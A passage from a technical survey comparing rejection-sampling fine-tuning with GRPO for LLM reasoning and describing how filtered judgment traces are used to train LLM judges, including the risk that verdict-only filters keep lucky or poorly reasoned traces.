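$$\nabla p = -(1-p)\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ fails}\big]$$

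A trainer could in principle move the model in the same direction by discarding every success and lowering the probability of the failures. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training on failures alone improved the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts (pass@$k$) for every $k$ up to 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO. Training on successes alone improved the first attempt but made the model worse when it had many attempts, because its outputs became less varied. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during one critical phase of training, an extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one.

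Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by counting how often a particular step appears in a small group of outputs. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ outputs pass, and that the step appears in $k^+$ passing outputs and $k^-$ failing ones. GRPO's total push on the step is proportional to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

GRPO raises the probability of a step only if the step is more common among passing outputs than among failing ones. RFT uses only the fraction of passing outputs that contain the step, $k^+/n$. If four of the eight outputs in a group pass, and a useless step appears in two of the passing outputs and three of the failing ones, GRPO lowers the probability of that step. RFT trains on the four passing outputs, including the two with the useless step, and its loss treats every token in them as correct.

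Imitation should also make the useless step somewhat rarer, because the model wrote it in five of its eight outputs and only half of the kept texts contain it. But until the trainer samples again, imitation pulls the rate towards 50% rather than zero. Small groups make the problem worse. If only one of four outputs passes, everything in that output is in all of the prompt's training data, whether or not it helped.

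A successful output can contain a lot of unhelpful material. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) fine-tuned a model on geometry solutions with correct answers, then audited 195 solutions in which the model had answered hard problems correctly. A GPT-5.4 critic that was not told which answers were correct found the reasoning supported in only 12. These solutions were selected, so the proportion may not hold for all of the model's output, but a second model or a human agreed with the critic on nearly all the verdicts they reviewed.

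Many steps in a failed output are sound, and an algorithm that lowers the probability of the entire output lowers the probability of those steps too. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 solutions with wrong answers from a dataset of R1 reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 31.67 points higher than the standard instruction-tuned Qwen model on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Training on an equal number of correct-answer solutions to the same problems raised the score by another 5 to 10 points. Much of the 31.67-point gain probably came from copying a stronger model's style of long reasoning.

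In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between learning from successes and learning from failures while training 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on 25,000 programming problems. Extra weight on successes made the models' entropy collapse, meaning that they concentrated their probability on fewer and fewer next tokens. Extra weight on failures produced fast early gains, but both the reward and the share of problems solved within 100 attempts later declined. The researchers' explanation is that failures differ so much from each other that most of their contributions cancel, leaving the model to change along a single direction. Failed outputs help most when combined with successful ones.

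### A test in which every step is checkable

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested their account on a small artificial language. Each of its 20 letters expands into one to three longer strings, and the task is to contract a long string back to a single target letter. They pretrained a 12-layer model on individual expansions and contractions, then compared RFT with GRPO. An output passed the check if it was well-formed and ended in the right letter, even if the intermediate steps broke the grammar. Since the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each step afterwards.

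Outputs were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one contraction at a time, so the model needed shortcuts. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then rewriting "bae" directly as "a" is a valid shortcut. Other shortcuts are wrong but can still lead to the right letter. Before this training, the model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems within 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels.

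RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off. GRPO overtook it and was still improving at the end of training, with its largest lead on the hardest problems. Both methods found valid shortcuts, but GRPO found more and reused them more consistently. RFT produced many more invalid shortcuts, and they remained a large share of all its shortcuts throughout training. These results are averages over three training runs.

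RFT and GRPO used the same prompts, the same optimiser, groups of four and fresh samples from the current model, so stale data cannot explain the gap. A likely cause is that RFT did not train on failed outputs. This may not be the only cause, because RFT kept every success and so gave less relative weight to hard prompts than GRPO did. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, and GRPO again learned valid shortcuts. That experiment did not include RFT, so it does not help compare the two methods.

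### Online rejection sampling comes close to GRPO

The most favourable evidence for RFT comes from mathematics. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT, the iterated method from 2023, with several reinforcement learning algorithms. In each iteration they drew 1,024 prompts from a collection of about 860,000 problems with known answers, sampled four solutions to each from the current model, and trained on the correct ones.

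They also tested RAFT++, which adds the probability ratio and clipping described above but still trains only on correct outputs. They tuned each algorithm's batch sizes and learning rate. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, using 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Method | Trains on failed outputs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
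| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT was almost level with PPO on the Qwen model and a point behind it on Llama. RAFT++ beat PPO on both and was within a point of GRPO. The table gives one number per method and no measure of variation between training runs, so the 0.2-point gap between RAFT++ and GRPO on Qwen could easily be chance. Plain RAFT, which is closest to RFT as most researchers use it, was 4.0 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 2.5 behind on Llama. Adding the ratio and clipping closed most of that gap without using failed outputs.

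Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's remaining advantage over RAFT++ to exploration. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down and fell behind. Its entropy had dropped much more quickly than GRPO's, so it was sampling less varied lines of reasoning. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 on Llama, entropy stayed steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training.

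They also investigated why GRPO beats REINFORCE. Their version of REINFORCE gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, so when all four answers to a prompt were wrong, training pushed the model away from them without showing it a better one. Removing these prompts produced the largest improvement in training reward, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. Such prompts get no weight in GRPO, and RFT discards them because they have no correct answers to keep. This may be why RFT did so well against REINFORCE without training on wrong answers.

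One result fits this explanation poorly. REINFORCE with mean subtraction did not reach a higher reward than plain REINFORCE, even though subtracting the group's mean reward also sets the contribution of an all-wrong prompt to zero. Some other effect of the subtraction must have offset the benefit, but the experiment does not show which. Reinforce-Rej, a variant that drops both all-wrong and all-correct prompts, scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, about the same as GRPO.

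### RFT falls behind when it samples once

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) reports a less favourable result for RFT. Chaudhry tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from its training objective or from ignoring prompts on which all samples agree. If the prompt selection were responsible, RFT should catch up when trained on the same selected prompts.

In this synthetic task, a program generates the problems and computes their answers. One hard example begins with the integers from 3 to 51, keeps those that are even and divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median, which is 652. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A problem counted as easy, medium or hard depending on the base model's success rate in eight attempts.

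Chaudhry compared RFT and GRPO using the same checker and the same three sets of training prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 outputs per prompt from the base model, kept every correct one after removing exact duplicates, and trained on them for several passes. GRPO took 300 steps, each with eight new outputs for each of eight prompts, or 19,200 outputs in total.

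Chaudhry tuned RFT carefully so that GRPO would be compared against a strong baseline. Each of the three RFT conditions had nine trial runs with different learning rates and training lengths. GRPO had no trial runs and used settings from an earlier study of the same task, with few changes. Chaudhry then trained three models per condition with different random seeds and tested them on 300 new problems. The table's greedy column shows accuracy with greedy decoding, and the sampled column shows average accuracy over eight random attempts.

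| Training | Prompts | Outputs sampled | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| RFT | easy | 19,200 | 65.9 | 53.5 |
| RFT | mixed | 19,200 | 69.6 | 54.4 |
| RFT | curated | 14,016 | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| RFT, three rounds | curated | 14,016 | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| GRPO | easy | 19,200 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| GRPO | mixed | 19,200 | 78.8 | 77.1 |
| GRPO | curated | 19,200 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
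| GRPO, reward for format only | mixed | 19,200 | 63.7 | 60.3 |

On the curated prompts, GRPO scored 77.8%, 10.9 points above RFT's 66.9%, and it led in all three pairs of runs (by 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points). GRPO sampled more outputs there, but it also led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts and 9.2 on the mixed ones, where the sampling budgets were equal. Single-round RFT raised sampled accuracy but barely changed greedy accuracy. A GRPO run that rewarded the model only for stating an explicit answer within the length limit also raised sampled accuracy, so RFT's gain may have come largely from better formatting.

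Chaudhry had registered a prediction that curation would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. This difference is close to the noise, because evaluating the same model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The result is enough to reject the prediction, but not to show that curation does harm.

GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the single-round RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO with mixed prompts 58.0%. RFT's rule of keeping every correct output helps explain the difference. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 outputs that RFT kept, or 7.5%. As GRPO improved, more of its groups were all correct or all wrong and dropped out of training. The share of such groups rose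 from 26–29% early on to 61–70% at the end, so the updates came from prompts that the model still sometimes failed. Chaudhry notes that a cap on the outputs per prompt might have narrowed the gap, but did not test one.

To measure the effect of fresher samples, Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, sampling from the latest model each time. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO, or about 30%. The three-round version also trained on more outputs and took more steps, so fresh sampling may account for only part of the gain. The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences together: GRPO used failed outputs, compared outputs within a group, refreshed its samples 300 times, had a higher learning rate and drew more outputs.

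GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but did not expand the range of problems it could solve. The base model solved 98% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts, compared with about 96% for the GRPO models. In the artificial-language experiment, by contrast, the starting model almost never solved the hardest problems, and it could discover new shortcuts during GRPO training.

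The study's evidence is limited to one synthetic task and one base model, and the study has a single author. GRPO also wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, which counted as a failure. When both methods were trained on the curated prompts, GRPO would still lead by 7.8 points on the main test if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong. On a separate set of longer problems, GRPO trained on the curated prompts led by 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from −2.5 to 8.5, but too many answers hit the limit to support a conclusion. The method that took less GPU time to train depended on the prompts. Excluding shared sampling, the three RFT models took 5.9 GPU-hours on the curated prompts, compared with 25.1 for GRPO, and 21.3 on the easy prompts, compared with 15.5 for GRPO.

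### Why the two results differ

The studies tested different versions of RFT. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model in every iteration and had a very large supply of problems. Chaudhry's main version sampled once from the base model and made several passes over outputs for at most 100 prompts. Training on correct outputs alone can come close to GRPO when the outputs are plentiful and sampled from the current model, but it can fall far short when they are sampled only once from the starting model. The partial recovery from three rounds is consistent with this. Nobody has tested RFT with fresh samples at every step on the counting task, so it is unknown how much of the 10.9 points it would recover.

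Fresh samples probably do not remove the whole difference between the two methods. RFT in the artificial-language experiment and RAFT++ in mathematics both used fresh samples, but RFT still levelled off early and RAFT++ still slowed down as its entropy fell. In both cases, the advantage of using failed outputs appeared late in training, so a short comparison could understate the difference that longer training would show.

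All of this evidence comes from reasoning tasks such as mathematics, programming and symbol manipulation, not from training judges. A guessed answer almost never passes the check on those tasks, whereas a pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time. The gaps between RFT and GRPO may therefore differ in size when training judges.

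## Using the procedure to train a judge

RFT can be used to train judges if the trainer treats judging as a task with a known answer. The verdict filter keeps a judgment trace only if its verdict matches the label. Even guesses often pass in pairwise judging, so accepted traces are easy to collect. It is harder to choose where to get the labels and which model should write the traces.

### One item, step by step

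Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, describe a pairwise version with these steps:

1. Take a question and two answers, one of which is known to be better.
2. Put the answers in random order as A and B, so that the label becomes "A" or "B".
3. Sample $N$ judgment traces.
4. Discard every trace whose verdict differs from the label. If none remains, drop the item.
5. Pick one of the remaining traces at random.
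6. Across the whole dataset, sample equal numbers of items with the labels "A" and "B".
7. Fine-tune on the result, with the loss on the judgment text only.

As an invented example, suppose a user asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 85 minutes. Answer A is "11:05". Answer B is "10:55. Remember to check for delays before you travel." The label is "A", and two of the sampled traces look like this:

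| Reasoning | Verdict | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 11:05. A is right, and B is ten minutes too early. | A | accepted |
| Both answers give a clear time. B also reminds the user to check for delays, which makes it more helpful. | B | rejected |

If nine of 15 traces end in "A", the trainer picks one of those nine. The filter compares only the verdicts, so the chosen trace may have reached "A" by luck.

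As in other uses of RFT, the loss excludes the prompt. Otherwise the model would also learn to write both answers in the prompt, including the worse one.

Step 6 is necessary because the filter can undo the random ordering. Suppose the judge tends to favour the first answer, so its pass rate on some hard items is 0.3 when the better answer comes first and 0.05 when it comes second. With 15 samples, the chance of at least one accepted trace is 99.5% in the first case and 54% in the second. About 65% of the surviving hard items would then have the label "A", and training on them would strengthen the bias. On easy items both chances are close to 1, so the labels stay balanced.

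### Sources of labels

Human preferences cover open-ended questions that no program can check. They are expensive, and Wang and colleagues note that they go out of date because they describe answers from older models. Some datasets contain ratings, which a trainer has to convert into preferences. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, each answer has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues added these up with weights of 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4 and treated the answer with the higher total as the better one, so they preferred the less verbose of two answers whose other ratings were equal.

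For questions with a known answer, a trainer can collect attempts from models, grade them, and pair a right one with a wrong one. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used up to 20 attempts per question from a pool of 12 models, so that its judge would learn from many kinds of answer. Fixed rules grade whole-number answers reliably but often fail on fractions and algebraic expressions. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore used reasoning models to compare each attempt with the reference answer. On competition problems with whole-number answers, the two grading methods disagreed in only 0.087% of cases, and the rules were right in all of those.

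A trainer can also build a pair so that one answer is worse. Xu and colleagues did this for tool use by inserting errors into correct function calls, such as a wrong data type or an extra argument. Ordinary prose is harder to make convincingly worse, and Wang and colleagues found an indirect way to do it. A model answers the user's question, then writes a closely related question with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer becomes the worse answer to the original question. If the user asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, the altered question might be about a cotton shirt. The worse answer is fluent and sensible, so the judge has to compare it with what the user asked. When Wang and colleagues instead prompted the model directly for a bad answer, the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the altered-question method.

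The weakness of constructed labels is that the construction can fail. In one of the paper's training examples, the user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers are 35%. In the accepted trace, the judge finds no error in either answer and picks A because of its wording.

Wang and colleagues compared several sources by training Llama-3-70B-Instruct for one round on each. The table shows RewardBench scores, overall and for three of the four categories.

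| Source of pairs and labels | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Human preferences about harmful answers | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K attempts, checked against the answer | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Coding questions, altered instruction | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning questions, altered instruction | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
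| Human ratings from HelpSteer2 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

Labels tended to help most in the category closest to their subject, and the broad human ratings gave the best overall result. But even labels on grade-school mathematics raised the safety score by 10 points, so some of the improvement must come from learning how to judge in general.

### Self-Taught Evaluators, round by round

Wang and colleagues at Meta wanted to train a judge without human preference labels. They started from WildChat, a collection of questions people had asked chatbots. They used an open model, Mixtral 8x22B, to sort the questions by topic, and kept 20,582 that it classed as reasoning. Mixtral also wrote both answers to each question with the altered-instruction method. For each pair, the team sampled 15 traces at a temperature of 0.7 and kept one correct trace.

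Training ran for five rounds. As in STaR, each round fine-tuned the original model, here Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on traces from the latest judge, except that the first round used traces from Mixtral.

| Round | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
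| 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 60.6 |

The RewardBench score rose by 12.9 points, mostly because of gains in Chat Hard and Safety. The training pairs may have prepared the judge for Chat Hard in particular, because a good answer to a slightly different question is much like the adversarial answers in that category. The Reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points, although every training question was a reasoning question.

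The improvement was much smaller on benchmarks that measure agreement with people. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and all of the increase came in the first round. GPT-4 scored 79.1%. On HelpSteer2, the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.1 points.

The paper compares the final 88.3 on RewardBench with 85.6 for the same model trained on HelpSteer2's human labels. But the 85.6 came from a single round, and a single round on the constructed pairs reached only 83.9. With more rounds, the HelpSteer2 judge reached 87.0 in the third and stayed there in the fourth. The constructed pairs led by 0.5 and 0.7 points in those two rounds, which could easily be chance. Constructed labels did about as well as human ones here, which is useful because they cost much less. Mixing the two kinds of data in various proportions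 gave between 83.3 and 85.8 after one round, so neither added much to the other.

The finished judge still had a position bias, despite the random order and the balanced labels. It scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second.

Smaller judges have since outscored it on RewardBench. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 91.0 for a judge with 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size, and Zhou and colleagues report 92.9 for one with 32 billion. Both judges were trained on another model's traces and had other kinds of training, so the higher scores do not isolate the effect of RFT.

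### Scores on single answers

Unlike a verdict on a pair, a score for a single answer can be nearly right. If people rated an answer 4 out of 5, a score of 3 is a smaller mistake than a score of 1, but a filter that requires an exact match discards both traces. The trainer could instead accept any score within one point of the label, but that rewards judges for giving middle scores. If the labels are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a judge that always answers 3 passes the exact filter on 20% of items and the looser one on 60%.

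Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by making the label binary. Their judge rates correctness from 0 to 4, and a cut-off at 2 turns the rating into "correct" or "incorrect", which is then compared with the label. A trace passes whether it rates a correct answer 3 or 4, so training teaches the judge to separate right answers from wrong ones but not to use the finer steps of the scale. Converting ratings into preferences, as Wang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2, has a similar drawback because it discards the size of the gap between the two answers' ratings.

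In other single-answer tasks, the verdict is harder to guess. One task that Xu and colleagues include asks the judge to find the step where a mathematical solution goes wrong. The verdict is the number of that step, or −1 if there is no error. For a ten-step solution, a random guess is right one time in 11, so far fewer lucky traces pass than in pairwise judging.

Verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" also need balancing. Zhou and colleagues built a test called Libra Bench from 3,740 answers that reasoning models gave to hard mathematics problems. Half of the answers are wrong, and the judge must decide whether each one is correct. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, recognised 91% of the correct answers but only 67% of the wrong ones. If a trainer sampled one trace per answer from R1 and kept those with the right verdict, 57% of the kept traces would have the verdict "correct", even though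 only half of the original answers were correct.

### Sampling from the judge itself

When the judge writes its own traces, the labels are the only new information in the training data, and the model learns to do more reliably what it already does some of the time. If a stronger model writes the traces instead, the procedure is distillation with a filter, because the data also carry that model's knowledge and way of reasoning.

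Wang and colleagues directly compared traces from different models, though with one run per setting and samplers of roughly similar strength. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct for one round on pairs written by Mixtral. With Mixtral's traces, its RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9. With its own traces, the score rose to 80.0, a little over half that gain. When Llama wrote both the pairs and the traces, it reached 81.4.

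Xu and colleagues at Salesforce argue for self-sampling because a teacher's traces differ from what the student would write, which makes imitation less effective, and because the result depends heavily on the choice of teacher. They consider online reinforcement learning too slow and compute-intensive for millions of items. They use iterated RFT as the main training method for their Foundational Automatic Evaluators (FARE).

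Their 2.5 million training items cover five tasks: choosing the better of two answers, finding a wrong step, checking an answer with a reference, checking one without a reference, and rating an answer from 1 to 5. The team split the items into batches. For each batch, the current judge wrote four traces per item at a temperature of 0.9. The team kept one correct trace per item at random, dropped items without one, and fine-tuned the current judge on the kept traces before moving to the next batch. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they never returned to the original model, and no item appeared twice. With 250,000 items per batch, the 20-billion-parameter judge went through about ten rounds. The 8-billion-parameter judge went through about 50 rounds, with 50,000 items per batch.

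Within each batch, training begins with the items on which all four traces were correct and ends with those on which only one was. For the smaller judge, this order raised the score on ProcessBench, a test of identifying wrong steps, from 53.4 to 58.0. The judge's average on pairwise benchmarks hardly changed (61.5 with random order and 61.1 with sorted order).

The next table compares each judge with the model it started from. The scores for JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call follow the stricter rule that the judge must be right in both orders.

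| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | Qwen3-8B after first stage | FARE-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (reasoning) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 40.6 | 51.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 80.3 |
| ProcessBench (wrong steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 38.3 | 63.5 |
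| Same verdict in both orders | 77.8 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 82.3 |

FARE-20B is the cleaner test of self-sampling, because it started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and learned only from its own traces. FARE-8B was first trained on filtered traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues had found the released version of Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they started from the pretrained model and had to teach it to judge first. FARE-8B is slightly worse than the released Qwen3-8B on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench and better on the other tests.

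FARE-20B improved on every test, but by very different amounts. The largest gain was on When2Call, though part of that gain may reflect familiarity with the task, because the training data included preference pairs from the same project. On RM-Bench, where the starting model already scored 89.9, FARE-20B gained only 0.6 points. Judges also became more consistent between the two orders as training went on. Xu and colleagues saw the same trend in an earlier run that started from a weaker model, and conclude that a large amount of data reduces position bias.

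The training made the judge much better at choosing among ten solutions to a problem from MATH. Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the solutions, solved 24.7% of the problems with greedy decoding. Accuracy was 29.8% when gpt-oss-20B chose the solution and 49.9% when FARE-20B chose it under the same prompt. A perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. One more round of RFT on just 15,000 coding pairs raised FARE-20B's accuracy at judging the quality of test cases by 10.5 points.

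Xu and colleagues show that self-sampling keeps working over millions of items. They did not train a version of FARE-20B on a teacher's traces, so their case against teachers relies on argument and earlier research.

### Sampling from a teacher

Zhou and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, had DeepSeek-R1 write the traces for their Libra-RM judges. They kept the traces with the right verdict and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with no instruction training. Judgment traces were a minority of the training data. The version that specialises in mathematics used 38,917 of them and 186,731 solutions to ordinary reasoning problems.

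The extra data helped modestly. Adding reasoning-problem solutions to the training data raised accuracy on Libra Bench from 76.2% to 77.1%, and adding answers to general questions raised the RewardBench score from 89.3 to 90.7. A model that is better at answering questions also seems to be somewhat better at judging answers.

The teacher, R1, scored 78.8% on Libra Bench, less than two points above the student. DeepSeek's general-purpose distillation of R1 into the same 32-billion-parameter base model scored 73.7%, which is 3.4 points below the student. That gap gives a rough idea of what the judging traces contributed, although the two training sets differ in other ways. Libra-RM scored higher than R1 only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which brought it to 81.7%.

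Zhang and colleagues trained the CompassJudger-2 judges from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the teacher. The teacher wrote eight traces per item, and the accepted traces went into the training set. Each trace follows a fixed outline: what the user wants, the strengths of each answer, the weaknesses of each answer, the reasoning, and the verdict. The training set also includes older public judgments that the teacher rewrote, synthetic comparisons and general instruction data. Ordinary supervised training on all of this data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over four judging benchmarks from 57.3 to 69.9. When the team removed the accepted traces written for public preference data, judging performance fell, especially on a benchmark called RMB. Removing the general instruction data had little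 effect on judging and mainly reduced the model's general ability.

A judge trained on traces sampled from a teacher can be an excellent product, but its score depends on the teacher as well as the labels. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model could do by learning from its own traces.

### Extra weight on the verdict

In a trace of 300 tokens, a one-token verdict makes up a 300th of the loss, although it is the only part that the label confirms. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second loss at that token. Let $v^+$ be the right verdict, $v^-$ a wrong one, $q$ the item and $t$ the part of the trace before the verdict. Their preferred version is a margin loss:

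$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - \log \pi_\theta(v^+ \mid q, t) + \log \pi_\theta(v^- \mid q, t)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the log-probability of the right verdict exceeds that of the wrong one by $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma = 10$, so the loss reaches zero only when the right verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one.

They derive this from the policy gradient and call it a policy-gradient loss, but it is closer to supervised learning with extra weight on the verdict token, because the traces come from a fixed teacher and the model in training never samples its own. The simplest case adds the log-probability of the right verdict a second time, which would be the same as counting the verdict token twice.

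The ablation compares three forms of the extra loss on the 7-billion-parameter model. The temperature version divides the log-probabilities by a constant before computing the loss, and the DPO version drops the reference model.

| Loss at the verdict token | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on accepted traces | 60.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 89.5 | 69.9 |
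| DPO version | 60.6 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 90.1 | 69.5 |
| Temperature version | 59.4 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 90.3 | 70.0 |
| Margin loss | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |

The margin loss raised the average by 2.2 points, and nearly two-thirds of that came from RMB. The other two forms made almost no difference to the average. Each setting has only one result, so the evidence for a general benefit is weak. Training the judge to be this certain may also make its probabilities less useful as scores, because nearly all of them would be close to 0 or 1.

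Xu and colleagues put more weight on the verdict by removing the reasoning from some accepted traces and changing the prompt to ask for only a verdict. They did this to 40% of the traces for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B, so their recipe is a mixture of RFT and label-only fine-tuning. They found no consistent trend across shares between 30% and 70% and did not test a share of zero, so it is unclear how much the mixture helps.

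Because the judges learned both formats, Xu and colleagues could test them with and without reasoning. On the five pairwise benchmarks, FARE-8B averaged 66.0 when it reasoned first and 69.2 when it gave only a verdict. FARE-20B scored about the same either way (72.6 with reasoning and 72.1 without), but on ProcessBench it fell from 84.4 to 73.3 without reasoning. Reasoning at test time therefore helped most with finding a specific error. It raised pairwise scores only slightly or lowered them, though the traces may still have helped during training.

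## Errors that pass a check on the verdict alone

The verdict filter does not check the reasoning in a judgment trace, so it accepts traces that reach the right verdict by luck and traces whose reasoning supports a mistaken label. Both kinds of error pass the filter more easily in judging than in mathematics.

### Lucky guesses

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *SELF-EXPLORE* that a correct final answer to a mathematics problem strongly suggests sound reasoning if the problem has enough possible answers, but not if the question is true/false or multiple-choice. A pairwise judge faces a question of the latter kind.

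A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the judge either knows the right verdict or guesses, and a guess is right with probability $g$. If the judge's accuracy is $a$, all of its wrong verdicts, a share of $1-a$, are failed guesses. For each failed guess there are $g/(1-g)$ successful ones on average, so among the accepted traces

$$\text{lucky share} = \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}$$

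For a random guess between two answers this reduces to $(1-a)/a$.

| Task | $g$ | Lucky share at $a=0.7$ | Lucky share at $a=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with 1,000 equally likely values | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Five options, random guess | 0.2 | 11% | 3% |
| Five options, guess with a shortcut | 0.3 | 18% | 5% |
| Two answers, random guess | 0.5 | 43% | 11% |
| Two answers, guess with a shortcut | 0.6 | 64% | 17% |

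The third row is based on CommonsenseQA, where Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics get about 30% of questions right without any reasoning. The 0.6 in the last row is an invented figure for a judge that uses a shortcut when in doubt, such as preferring the longer answer. A shortcut that works more often than chance makes the judge more accurate, but it also fills the training data with traces in which the judge never compared the answers properly.

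The model assumes correct labels, a judge that errs only when it guesses, and a trainer who keeps every accepted trace. Real judges also make mistakes when they are not guessing, so fewer of their errors are failed guesses, and lucky guesses make up a smaller share of accepted traces than the model predicts. The problem also occurs in mathematics, where Yue and Qu audited geometry solutions and found that few of the correct answers had well-supported reasoning.

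Keeping one trace per item gives hard items more weight, but it also gives lucky guesses more weight if the judge knows some items and always guesses on the others. A judge with 70% accuracy then knows 40% of the items and guesses on 60%. With 15 samples per item, nearly every guessed item yields at least one accepted trace, so keeping one trace per item raises the share of lucky guesses among the training examples from 43% to 60%.

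### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how often real judges are right for bad reasons. Gemini-3-Pro compared each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation and rejected reasoning that missed the differences that decided the case. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons, next to the lucky share that the formula predicts for random guessing.

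| Judge | Accuracy | Right verdicts with unsound reasoning | Predicted lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 34% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2% | 50.7% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 31% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 32% |

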